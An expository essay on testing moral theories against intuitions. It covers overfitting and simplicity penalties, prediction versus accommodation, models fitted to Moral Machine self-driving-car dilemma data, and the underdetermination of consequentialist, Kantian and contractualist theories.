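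Hanson's blog post *Minimal Morality* argues that if our moral intuitions are extremely unreliable, we should trust only the simplest pattern in them, which is that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else cares. For example, if you drop your pencil and want it back, you should pick it up. Hanson thinks this leads to something close to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, and to the economist's standard of efficiency.

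The pencil example isn't enough to establish this, because an egoist, who thinks everyone should pursue their own wants, would also tell you to pick it up when nobody else cares. Hanson can add that we also think it good for other people to get what they want. This counts against egoism, but it doesn't settle what to do when people's wants conflict, as they do in most moral problems.

The argument also weakens as the intuitions become less reliable. At an error rate of 50%, A and B both have a log-likelihood of −13.86, so A wins only because of the complexity penalty. We would then be choosing A by default, without support from the data. Hanson infers a high error rate from the effects of wording and from disagreement within and between cultures. Both are real, but some of the disagreement may come from a bias that a whole culture shares, and a simple principle can fit a shared bias as easily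 as it fits the truth.

### Kant on marriage

Powers thinks ethicists have long been overfitting, and takes Kant as an example. Kant's formula about treating humanity as an end doesn't distinguish between men and women, so it seems to condemn the unequal marriages of his day. Yet Kant defended those marriages by appealing to the husband's superiority to his wife.

Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view, but describes how a model like his could go wrong. People around Kant saw nothing wrong with unequal marriage. If we treat their judgment as data, the formula makes a false prediction, which we can repair by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. The repaired model also implies that inequality between men and women in pay and public life is acceptable. Powers concludes that Kant might have noticed something wrong with the clause even though he couldn't see that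 the judgment behind it was false.

A complexity penalty would probably not have helped Kant. Suppose he had collected five verdicts that approved of a husband's authority, and had given each a 5% chance of being false because nearly everyone he knew agreed with them. A single clause that made his theory match all five would have gained almost 15 points, against a penalty of one. Even if he had treated the five as one shared judgment, the clause would have gained nearly three points. Only a reason to doubt the judgments could have changed the result, such as the fact that the men who made them benefited from the arrangement. A false clause can therefore pass a reasonable test for overfitting and still produce more false predictions.

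### Choosing cases to avoid overfitting

Powers sees the same danger in revising principles to fit new trolley cases. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations. Philosophers who write about self-defence and moral responsibility have produced similar collections. Powers thinks it far more likely that some revisions fitted mistakes than that every revision was an improvement.

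Scientists often guard against overfitting by setting aside part of the data, called a holdout, and testing the finished model on it. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because it isn't clear how to choose which cases to hold back, or whether ethicists have enough good data to spare any. Famous cases are also hard to hold back, because a philosopher who has known the footbridge case for 20 years can't build a theory as though she had never heard of it. Holdouts make more sense for large collections of judgments that the theorist has not seen.

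Powers would also use simplicity only to break ties, which is a smaller role than Akaike's rule gives it. By that standard A can't beat B at any error rate, because B fits the data better. Powers objects that a more complicated model may explain more, and that nobody knows how to weigh this against its complexity. Looking at what most models agree on doesn't help either, because the best moral models agree about easy cases and differ about the ones ethicists want to settle.

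Powers's preferred remedy is to be more selective about cases. We should be most willing to revise a model when it fails on cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. Powers got the idea from Gettier cases, in which someone has a well-supported belief that is true only by luck. Undergraduates can invent good ones in five minutes, which suggests that the cases have something in common.

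The rule "you can harm one person to save many" covers both the bystander case and the footbridge case. Powers is less sure that it covers Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. If you turn the trolley, it will hit one person, whose body will stop the tractor. A moral law would have to give the right answer here, but a model of ordinary emergencies might not need to. If the model gives a strange answer, the modeller can decide that the case was outside its range and leave the model unchanged.

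Leaving out such cases can have the same effect as a penalty. If the four verdicts that A misses were all about tractors, removing them would leave A and B with equal scores on the other 16, and A would win the tie.

But it isn't obvious that the rule excludes the Tractor Case, where you do harm one person to save five. Powers admits to having no exact test for when a rule is too complicated. The choice of which cases to exclude can decide which theory wins. Thomson's argument against the Kantian idea about using people depends on the loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line. If the loop is too contrived to count, that argument fails. A tester should therefore fix the rule for generating cases before working out what any theory predicts about them. It also helps to report the scores with and without the contrived cases.

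### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Douglas Portmore (2023), in *Moral Theory*, rejects simplicity as a standard and recognises only four explanatory virtues: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. This is a limited challenge to Akaike's rule, which penalises complexity only for the sake of better predictions. Portmore also warns against overfitting, and someone who accepts his list can criticise B because its four exceptions are unrelated. But if a complicated theory unifies and predicts just as well as a simple one, Powers would choose the simple one, while Portmore's list gives no reason to prefer it.

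Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to rely on simplicity. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, offers an answer for ethics based on Sober's argument about science. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because they would be very unlikely to write the same essay independently. Similarly, a single explanation of many moral facts may be more probable than a separate explanation for each.

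Suppose ten kinds of act are wrong, including injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. If each is wrong for its own reason, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong, and only one matches what we find. If a single feature makes acts wrong, such as causing suffering, and it could have been any of 20 features, there are only 20 possible combinations. If each theory's combinations are equally likely, what we find is about 50 times as probable on the single-feature theory.

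Ross would not accept that the combinations are equally likely. He thought it self-evident that breaking a promise is wrong unless something outweighs it, so he would not have given even odds that breaking one is fine. If each of the ten had a 95% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong with a probability of about 60%. On the single-feature theory that probability is still one in 20, so the argument now favours Ross by about 12 to one.

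Zhao accepts that the conclusion depends on what people already believe. It will appeal to those who expect morality to be simple or who distrust their moral judgments. Moral naturalists tend to expect simplicity because nature has so often turned out to have simple explanations. Realists who think moral facts are separate from nature have less reason to expect it.

This fits a more general view in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, that simplicity in science stands in for background facts, which are what justify preferring the simpler theory. We trust a simple curve when we already know something about the process that produced the data. It is hard to say what the corresponding facts would be in ethics. Physicists can cite simple laws that succeeded, but ethicists have no agreed moral laws to cite.

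Zhao's argument also needs moral facts for the simpler theory to match, so anti-realists can't use it. Convenience seems a poor reason for them to accept a simple theory on which you may kill one person to save five. Simple theories may not be more convenient anyway, since people judge most everyday cases without effort, while a utilitarian may have to work out the effects of many possible acts.

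Shelly Kagan objects to exceptions for a different reason. He rejects "dangling distinctions", which a theory treats as morally important although nothing more general explains why. A principle based on skin colour might fit a slaveholder's intuitions perfectly, but this would do nothing to justify it. Zhao replies that many of us accept some unexplained distinctions even after reflection, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Kagan would have to show that these are as arbitrary as distinctions based on skin colour.

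Anti-realists have a good reason to penalise complexity if they only want to predict people's judgments. Forster and Sober's argument then applies directly, because we can test whether the simpler theory better predicts new judgments. A realist would still have to defend the inference from people's judgments to the moral facts.

Greco's blog post *Biting Bullets* mentions a challenge to the idea that extra parameters are dangerous. Modern AI models have enormous numbers of them and often predict well. Greco reports Williamson's reply that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and can't get it from a model too complicated to follow. That won't satisfy someone who wants a moral model purely for its predictions. A better answer for them is that engineers train AI models on vast amounts of data and test them on held-back examples, which nobody can do with a few dozen famous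 cases.

### Predicting new judgments and fitting old ones

When Ross published his theory in 1930, philosophers had not yet thought of the transplant case. He believed that the duty not to harm people is usually stronger than the duty to help them, but he didn't say how much stronger. His followers can now decide that the duty not to harm outweighs saving five lives, and the theory will fit the verdict. Philosophers of science call this accommodation. If Ross had given a figure in 1930 that implied the verdict, his theory would have predicted it, which would have been more impressive.

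It isn't obvious why it should matter whether a theory came before or after the verdict it fits, since the theory and the verdict are the same either way. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodating known data is a problem only when theorists don't guard against overfitting. A theorist who knows the data can keep adding parts until the theory fits. This isn't possible before the data are known, so a correct prediction is evidence that the theory has captured a real pattern. Scientists seem to agree that the difference matters. *State of the field* describes a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data she already had, and quotes the view that this would be a kind of dishonesty close to inventing results.

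Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, is the favourite example of successful prediction in ethics. Around 1785 he argued that sex between men, then punishable by death in England, harmed nobody and should not be a crime. In a book published in 1789, he argued that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Few of his contemporaries agreed with him on either subject, but many more people do now. Kant's writings from the 1790s condemn homosexuality and deny that we owe anything directly to animals. Some Kantians have since argued that Kant's principles protect animals, but only after opinion had begun to change.

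Bentham didn't choose his principle to fit his neighbours' judgments. Still, his success in anticipating later opinion is evidence for the principle only if opinion has moved towards the truth. A critic who thinks the older judgments were correct will say that Bentham predicted a change of fashion. Utilitarians also helped to change people's minds about animals, and a prediction is less impressive when its author's followers help to bring it about. Bentham's conclusion about homosexuality is better evidence in this respect, since he never published his essay on it.

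The more serious problem is that people remember the successes. Bentham's principle also implies that the surgeon should operate if nothing else is at stake, and opinion shows no sign of moving that way. A proper test would have to count every unpopular conclusion that utilitarians and their rivals drew in the 1780s, including the failures. It should also check whether a simpler principle would have done as well. "Don't punish people for things that harm nobody" gives the right answer about homosexuality without requiring anyone to maximise anything.

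A tester today can avoid most of these problems by writing down each theory's predictions before collecting the judgments. If someone writes new cases after the theories are final, the tester doesn't need to hold back old ones, which partly answers Powers's doubts about holdouts. Fitting old judgments can still give a theory some support, provided the theorist reports how many versions they tried and how many exceptions they added.

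### Cases far from the data

A theory may predict new cases well only because they resemble the old ones. The earlier curve through the five points is off by about half a unit at x = 0.5, but at x = 10 it gives 955 when the true value is 10. Within the range of the data, the large terms in its equation nearly cancel, but as x increases, the term with the highest power grows faster than the others.

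Simple theories can fail in this way too. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight you hang on it, so a straight line will fit dozens of careful measurements. But if you hang a car on the spring, it will bend out of shape or snap. You couldn't have predicted this from the measurements, because they all came from the range in which the line works.

Similarly, on one version of utilitarianism we should maximise total wellbeing, and on another we should maximise average wellbeing. The two always agree when our choice doesn't affect how many people there will be, so our verdicts about trolleys or promises can't favour one over the other. Now compare a world of 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 80, with a world of 1,000 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. The second has the larger total, 1,000 billion against 800 billion, but the first has the higher average. Even a perfect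 fit with our verdicts about trolleys is no reason to trust either version in this comparison.

Collecting intuitions about worlds with far larger populations would extend the data, but those intuitions may be less reliable, since nobody can picture a trillion lives. A tester should instead record the range of cases the data cover, including how many people each case affects, how certain the outcomes are, and whether the choice changes who will exist. The tester should list predictions outside that range separately and place much less confidence in them. Someone who offers a theory as a model can decline to apply it there, but someone who offers it as a moral law has to accept what it implies and needs an argument for it that doesn't depend on its fit with familiar cases.

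## Testing moral principles on large sets of human judgments

With only 20 verdicts, the choice between a simple theory and a complicated one depends heavily on a guess about the error rate. Millions of verdicts let researchers measure how well a set of principles predicts people's answers to dilemmas that weren't used to build it, though this doesn't show whether those answers are right. Much of this work uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save.

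### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw up to 13 dilemmas in a session and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the car will kill one group if it stays on course or another if it swerves.

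The website builds its dilemmas by varying nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to save them. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. They can combine into millions of dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover.

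The researchers measured the effect of each factor by averaging over all the others. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also strongly preferred saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people.

Everyone in the sample chose to visit the website, so people without internet access or any interest in such a game are missing. More visitors won't correct this bias. The standard error of the age result is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it measures only random error. Some answers may also come from bots. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a 2026 study that uses the data, screens out bots and keeps only respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers, which leaves unusually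 keen visitors.

The dilemmas also don't test Ross's duty to keep promises, because the characters are strangers and nobody has promised them anything. The nine factors don't include the difference between killing someone as a means and as a side effect. The website tested that difference in a separate mode with only the bystander, loop and footbridge cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* used the data from that mode. A model could therefore predict people's judgments about the self-driving car dilemmas perfectly and still mispredict their judgments about the footbridge case.

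### Using a neural network to find missing principles

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for principles that would predict these decisions and that people could understand. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Akaike's penalty of one point of log-likelihood per parameter had little effect with so much data. Over a million decisions, a gain of only 0.01 points per decision adds up to 10,000 points, enough to offset the penalty for thousands of extra parameters. By this standard, a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters beat a simple model with 22.

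The researchers instead used the network as a guide to improving the simple model. A neural network learns to make predictions from examples, without anyone specifying which principles to use. This network's 42 inputs recorded the characters on each side, the side the car was heading towards, and the crossing signal. The researchers trained it on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. They kept all the answers to each dilemma in the same set, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising how other people had answered the same question.

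They also fitted a simple choice model to the same data. It gives each character a weight and adds up the weights on each side. If the totals are *L* and *R*, the probability that someone saves the left side is e^*L*/(e^*L* + e^*R*). For example, if the left side totals 2 and the right side totals 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will save the left.

The researchers called this model "Utilitarian", but it isn't act utilitarianism, since it can give a woman more weight than a man only because people tend to save women. Their "Deontological" model left out the characters and used two principles, one against swerving and one against saving people who were crossing illegally. A "Hybrid" model combined the other two models.

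Next, they looked for the Hybrid model's worst mistakes. The obvious way is to compare its predictions with people's answers, but the answers contain noise. If *f* is the true pattern, *g* is the model's prediction, and the data are *f* plus random noise with variance σ², then

expected squared gap between data and model = expected squared gap between *f* and *g* + σ²

In a large collection of dilemmas, the biggest gaps are often the noisiest, so a modeller who adds a principle for each one is overfitting. The researchers therefore compared the Hybrid model with the network's predictions, which smooth out much of the noise. Using the predictions works better than using the raw data once the network's own errors are small enough. The researchers assumed they were small enough when the network predicted judgments of new dilemmas better than the choice model did.

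The method takes its name from "regret", a machine-learning term for avoidable loss. It counts an error against a simple model only if a better model could have avoided that error.

The largest gap between the models' predictions and the raw data was for a dilemma in which a car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, while the Hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so they rejected the data for the first dilemma.

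They were surely right, but random noise can't explain the error. If about 17% of people would really kill the humans, 645 out of 649 would almost never do so by chance. A bot or a recording fault seems more likely. The network helped here because the fault affected one dilemma but not its neighbours. If a bias had affected all 45 dilemmas, the network would have learned it as part of the pattern.

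### Adding principles

The largest gaps between the Hybrid model's predictions and the network's followed a pattern. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, illustrates it with a case in which a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

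People seemed to treat a choice between humans and animals as a special case, in which other considerations mattered less, so the researchers added a principle that favours humans in such cases. They found a similar pattern when one side was old and the other young, and added principles for all six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built in. They fitted the model again, looked for the largest remaining gaps, and repeated the process until the model predicted about as well as the network.

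| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Deontological: two principles | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian: a weight for each character | 71.9% |
| Hybrid: both of these | 75.6% |
| First round: six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Second round: further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Third round: combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| Fourth round: combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
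| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting each dilemma's most common answer | 80.4% |

The two original deontological principles raised accuracy by 3.7 points over the character weights alone, and the four rounds of additions raised it by another 1.2. No model could get close to 100% without knowing who was answering, because people disagree. The 80.4% in the last row overstates the ceiling because the method used to calculate it draws on the same answers it predicts. If only one person answered a dilemma, the method automatically gets that answer right.

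For comparison, the researchers used a more automatic method, a statistical program that started with the basic features and all their two-way and three-way combinations, 1,562 in total, and repeatedly removed those that didn't clearly help. The resulting model had 181 features and 75.8% accuracy, making it slightly less accurate than the hand-built model was after one round. These combinations did not include a contrast like humans against animals, which depends on every character in the dilemma at once.

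The final hand-built model is simpler than a neural network, but it still has more than 200 weights, and reading them one at a time is misleading. For example, a dog has a weight of 0.333 and a homeless person 0.208, but the model doesn't favour dogs over homeless people, because a separate principle about humans and animals adds 1.034 to the human side. The added principles are only loosely "deontological", since one of them favours women over men, which is not a Kantian duty.

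### Checking three of the findings

The researchers had repeatedly revised the model to fit the same data, so they chose three effects, publicly recorded what they expected to find, and then tested the effects on 2,086 new people.

The first was that people give criminals less protection than other humans. When participants chose between a human and a dog, they saved a criminal 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the version, and a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man 79% to 91% of the time. They saved the criminal less often in all 18 comparisons. But they still saved criminals more often than the Moral Machine's visitors, who had done so 37% to 56% of the time. The experiment therefore confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

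The second effect concerned children who cross illegally. If a model just adds up weights, its prediction for a choice between a girl and an old woman shouldn't change when another woman is added to each side. When the girl was crossing legally, this addition made little difference in the Moral Machine data. But when she was crossing illegally and the car was heading towards the old woman, 72% of people saved the girl if she was alone, and only 61% saved her side if she was with an adult. Perhaps people excuse a child for breaking the rule but not the adult beside her.

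The new experiment found three of the four differences the researchers expected, and no clear difference in seven of the eight cases where they expected none. But the results in the paper's supplement are in the opposite direction. In the same dilemma, they show 73% saving the girl alone and 81% saving her with an adult. The researchers may have swapped two column headings, but if the headings are right, the experiment contradicts the explanation it was meant to support.

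The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were breaking the law. If the car was heading towards a woman and a man stood on the other side, people treated her about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. They treated a man in her place almost as if he were crossing illegally. In the new experiment, 14% saved the man when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. For the woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. People treated large pedestrians like the men and athletes like the women. All eight results matched the predictions.

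These effects change predictions in a small share of the dilemmas, so a tester who only wanted the best overall score would have had little reason to look for them.

### Models of individuals

The choice models above make the same prediction for everyone. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, gave each person their own weights. They described the characters by more general features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor, and then estimated how much each person cared about each feature.

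Thirteen answers are too few to estimate this many weights separately. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, such as their country. Their model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates each person's weights and the group average together. It also estimates which weights tend to rise and fall together. If people who care a lot about babies usually care a lot about pregnant women, the model can use a person's answer about a baby to estimate both weights.

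They tested the model on people who had completed a session, using each person's first eight answers to predict the last five. Its accuracy benefited from combining individual and group information, and kept improving as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. A model that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's answers to learn about another.

Among 1,727 respondents in the United States, people tended to take longer over choices where the model's predicted probability of each answer was near 50%. The researchers had not used response times to fit the weights, so this is independent evidence that the model captured something about how hard the choices were.

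Individual weights also help in estimating error. If a person consistently saves the young while most of the group saves the old, a hierarchical model can treat this as stable disagreement rather than noise. But the group average isn't necessarily a norm that the group accepts. If half the members strongly favour the young and half strongly favour the old, the average may not match any member's view.

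Researchers still use weights like these. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 of them to the answers from each of 137 countries and treats each country as a single voter. This makes countries easy to compare but hides disagreement within them.

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* starts from moral theories instead. For each of 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas, it counts how often the person followed or broke a principle belonging to each theory. It leaves out sex, fitness and social status because the theories it tests don't distinguish between people on those grounds. This is closer to how a philosopher would test a theory, but it can't reveal a principle that nobody thought to include.

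Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, a language model they put online in 2021, on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. It didn't need a fixed list of features, so users could type in any act. It handled many ordinary cases well, but users soon found that irrelevant or reassuring phrases could change its answers. For example, adding that an atrocity would make everybody happy could change its answer from condemnation to approval. Its high average score on ordinary cases had not shown that it would respond sensibly to unusual ones.

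### What forced choices hide

People taking part in the Moral Machine can't say that a person's sex or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether offering that option changes people's answers. They asked participants in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should choose between two groups of people. Of the participants who had to favour men or women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

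To test whether people chose that answer because it didn't mention killing, Bigman and Gray ran a second study in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even then, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. But 53.1% still preferred to spare people who crossed the road legally over those who crossed illegally.

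A tester can't take a forced answer in the Moral Machine as the person's considered view of how much men and women matter. Someone may think that cars should ignore sex and still lean towards saving the woman if forced to pick, so these results don't show that the Moral Machine's visitors answered insincerely. Bigman and Gray also asked about a general policy, while the Moral Machine's visitors judged one accident at a time.

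Some values can't show up in separate choices. Flanigan and Si prove this mathematically, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose two goods become available at different times, and each can go to Ann or Ben. Carol mainly wants each of them to get one, but she cares slightly more about Ann, her sister. If you ask her who should get the first good, her concern for equality can't settle it. It favours Ann if Ben will get the second good, and Ben if Ann will get it. If Carol gives both possibilities equal weight, they cancel out, and she picks Ann because Ann is her sister. She picks Ann again when you ask about the second good.

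A model fitted to these answers will represent Carol as caring only about family and give Ann both goods, which Carol would consider almost the worst result. Asking her a thousand more questions of the same kind won't help, and neither will a better method of analysis, because someone who doesn't care about equality would give the same answers. The tester has to ask about the overall distribution, or ask Carol what she is trying to achieve.

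The same problem could affect the Moral Machine. Someone might want cars to spread the risk of death fairly between men and women over many accidents, but they can't express this by choosing the outcome of one accident.

People may also be undecided. Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of 20 participants. They then simulated undecided people who had to choose anyway, whether by tossing a coin, following their most important value, or favouring whoever was most like themselves. The weights estimated from these choices were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. A model can therefore choose well in most cases while seriously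 misdescribing what someone cares about.

### What accurate prediction shows

If adding a principle helps a model predict people's answers to new dilemmas, those answers depend on something the principle captures and the rest of the model missed. This holds for people and dilemmas like those in the data. It doesn't show that people are applying the principle, consciously or unconsciously, since a different set of principles might predict the same answers.

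A principle can be important even if adding it raises overall accuracy only slightly. The first round of additions raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, but it corrected badly wrong predictions for dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally and an animal wasn't. Testers should report accuracy for each type of dilemma as well as the total.

A model can also become more accurate by including a prejudice, just as it can by including a good moral reason. In their earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues tested a model that gave all humans one weight and all animals another. It predicted 63.0% of decisions correctly. Giving each character its own weight raised this to 73.2%, largely because people don't treat all humans alike. The website's design makes the gain larger, since many dilemmas set a man against a woman or an old person against a young one, and a model that weights all humans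 equally does no better than chance on these.

Some of these unequal weights might have a justification. A utilitarian could say that a child usually has more years of life to lose than an old person, or that a doctor may save other people. Saving an executive over a homeless person is much harder to justify. But if people favour both children and executives, adding principles that favour them will improve the model in the same way. The argument about years of life gives some support to the principle favouring children, but predictive success gives no comparable support to the one favouring executives.

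The judgments are evidence that executives matter more only if there is some reason to trust them on this subject. Bigman and Gray's results are a reason to doubt them, since most people rejected the distinction when given the option. Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias. A principle describing that bias would then predict people's choices well, but nobody should conclude that cars ought to follow it.

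Awad and colleagues pointed out that the strong preference for saving children conflicts with a 2017 ruling by a German ethics commission that cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. They did not claim that policymakers must do what the majority prefers, but they thought officials who follow the rule should be ready to explain it to the public. Those officials can use data on people's judgments to estimate how much opposition to expect. The case for or against the rule, however, has to come from moral argument.

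## Choosing between theories that give the same verdicts

Two theories that give the same verdict on every case fit any set of verdicts equally well, so a tester can't choose between them by collecting more verdicts. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and they first studied it in science. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter by Marius Baumann, gives the example of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the planets' paths, and Copernicus, who put the sun there. For a time both theories seemed to account for everything astronomers could observe. The theories couldn't both be true, but astronomers could use either one to predict where Mars would appear, so finding it there didn't show which was right.

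That tie ended when Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases like the moon's, which Ptolemy's system ruled out. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), Baumann argues that moral theories can tie permanently, and that theories from different traditions can agree on every verdict while disagreeing about why the verdicts hold. Consequentialists, who include utilitarians, explain what makes an act right by its outcome, Kantians by respect for persons, and contractualists by principles that people could agree on. Textbooks usually say that these traditions also disagree about which acts are right. Franz Dietrich and Christian List had published the same comparison with science in 2017.

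### Turning a duty into a ranking of outcomes

In 1993 the philosopher Jamie Dreier described consequentializing, a method for copying a theory's verdicts. You take whatever the theory treats as morally relevant and make it part of the consequences.

Suppose Maya has borrowed a van and promised to return it by noon. Tom and Lena have each promised to help a friend move house this afternoon, and each will break that promise unless Maya lets them use the van. The three promises matter equally, and nothing else is at stake. The theory we want to copy has one duty, which is never to break a promise, even to prevent other broken promises. It implies that Maya must return the van.

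The first step is to count breaking a promise as part of the outcome. Baumann's chapter *Going Algorithmic* explains that consequentializers usually take an outcome to include everything that would be true if the agent did the act. So if Maya keeps the van, the outcome includes her having broken a promise.

This isn't enough to copy the duty. If every broken promise is equally bad, Maya should keep the van, because one broken promise is better than two. Treating Maya's promise as more important than the others doesn't help either. Let *m*, *t* and *l* stand for how bad it is for Maya, Tom and Lena to break a promise. Maya should return the van only if *m* > *t* + *l*. But the duty applies to Tom too, so if he could prevent the other two broken promises by breaking his own, we would need *t* > *m* + *l*. Adding the two inequalities gives *m* + *t* > *m* + *t* + 2*l*, which is impossible if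 *l* is positive.

Consequentializers therefore rank outcomes separately for each person. Relative to Maya, it is worse that she breaks a promise than that Tom and Lena do, and relative to Tom, it is worse that he breaks one than that the others do. This doesn't mean that breaking her promise would make Maya's own life go worse.

Suppose Maya can avoid breaking two of her own promises tomorrow only by breaking one today. The duty still forbids her to break one today, but a ranking that counts all her broken promises equally favours doing so. The ranking must therefore depend on the time as well. Relative to Maya now, any outcome in which she breaks a promise now is worse than any outcome in which she doesn't, and the outcomes within each group rank equally.

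| What makes an outcome worse | Breaking one promise prevents two breaches by other people | Breaking one promise today prevents two of Maya's own tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| More broken promises, whoever breaks them | Break it | Break it |
| More promises broken by Maya | Keep it | Break it |
| Maya breaks a promise now | Keep it | Keep it |
| *The original duty* | *Keep it* | *Keep it* |

The time-relative ranking matches the duty whenever Maya can keep every promise that is due now. If two of her promises conflict, the duty forbids both options, while the ranking ranks them equally and so permits either. Consequentializers have proposed further adjustments for such dilemmas, and Baumann leaves open whether they can overcome every technical problem.

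Philosophers can also copy a consequentialist theory's verdicts in a nonconsequentialist theory. Douglas Portmore suggests that a Kantian could say we treat humanity as an end exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. This Kantian would tell the surgeon in the transplant case to operate, as an act utilitarian would. This method works only if the principle is vague enough to be interpreted in this way. The principle "Do what benefits God's chosen people" can't match utilitarianism's verdicts, because utilitarianism sometimes requires the chosen people to suffer for others.

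A cruder method is to list every verdict of the consequentialist theory as a separate commandment. The list has no verdict for cases that aren't on it, so a tester can use a new case to distinguish the list from the theory.

### Parfit's three theories

Derek Parfit used no such recipe in *On What Matters* (2011). He tried to find the best version of each of the three main moral traditions, and concluded that these versions give the same verdicts. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) sets out the steps of his argument.

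Parfit's Kantian theory tells everyone to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Parfit thought that everyone has reasons to want the outcome that is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. If so, everyone could rationally will the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, and they are also the ones that rule consequentialism tells people to follow. He added that nobody could reasonably reject them, which is the test that the contractualist T. M. Scanlon proposed. Parfit said that supporters of the three theories had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If he was right, the theories share all their principles, and so all their verdicts.

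Suppose these principles forbid breaking one promise even to prevent two other promises from being broken. All three theories then imply that Maya must return the van. The rule consequentialist says she must because general acceptance of the principles would make things go best, the Kantian because everyone could rationally will their acceptance, and the contractualist because nobody could reasonably reject them.

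Critics have attacked the claim about reasons. The best principle for some emergency might require you to let your own child die to save two strangers. Parfit's argument requires that you could rationally will that everyone accept this principle. If your reasons to save your child decisively outweigh the impartial ones, you couldn't, and the Kantian and the rule consequentialist will disagree about the case. Parfit's argument also doesn't cover act utilitarianism.

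Baumann's chapter *Looking Back and Ahead* argues that such different theories could agree on everything because their supporters have spent generations revising them in response to each other's counterexamples. Consequentialists added other kinds of good to Bentham's pleasure, and Ross let duties give way when the consequences were terrible enough. These revisions make the agreement less surprising, but also weaker as evidence, because philosophers fitted the theories to verdicts they already knew.

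### One theory in different words

Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist copy differ only in wording, just as two people don't disagree if one says that water at sea level boils at 100 degrees Celsius and the other says 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He suspects that calling an outcome good tells us little beyond what to choose. If so, "it is worse relative to Maya now that she breaks her promise" means little more than that she must keep it.

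Baumann replies that the theories give opposite explanations. Breaking the promise is wrong in itself on the original theory, but on the copy it is wrong because of how its outcome ranks. These explanations can differ even if they apply to exactly the same acts. Andrew Schroeder gives an example based on Frances Kamm's view that people are inviolable, meaning that nobody may treat them in certain ways. A copy of Kamm's theory would count each violation as a bad outcome. But Kamm's claim is about people's status, which no act can change, even one that violates someone.

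In *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of the book, Baumann compares Dreier's view with a proposal by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book and the old one differ only in how they use those words, though they seem to contradict each other. Quine thought we could treat any two theories this way if they make the same observable predictions. Baumann answers that we learn what "electron" means from physics, whereas we understand "good outcome" before we study any moral theory, so people can really disagree about which outcomes are good.

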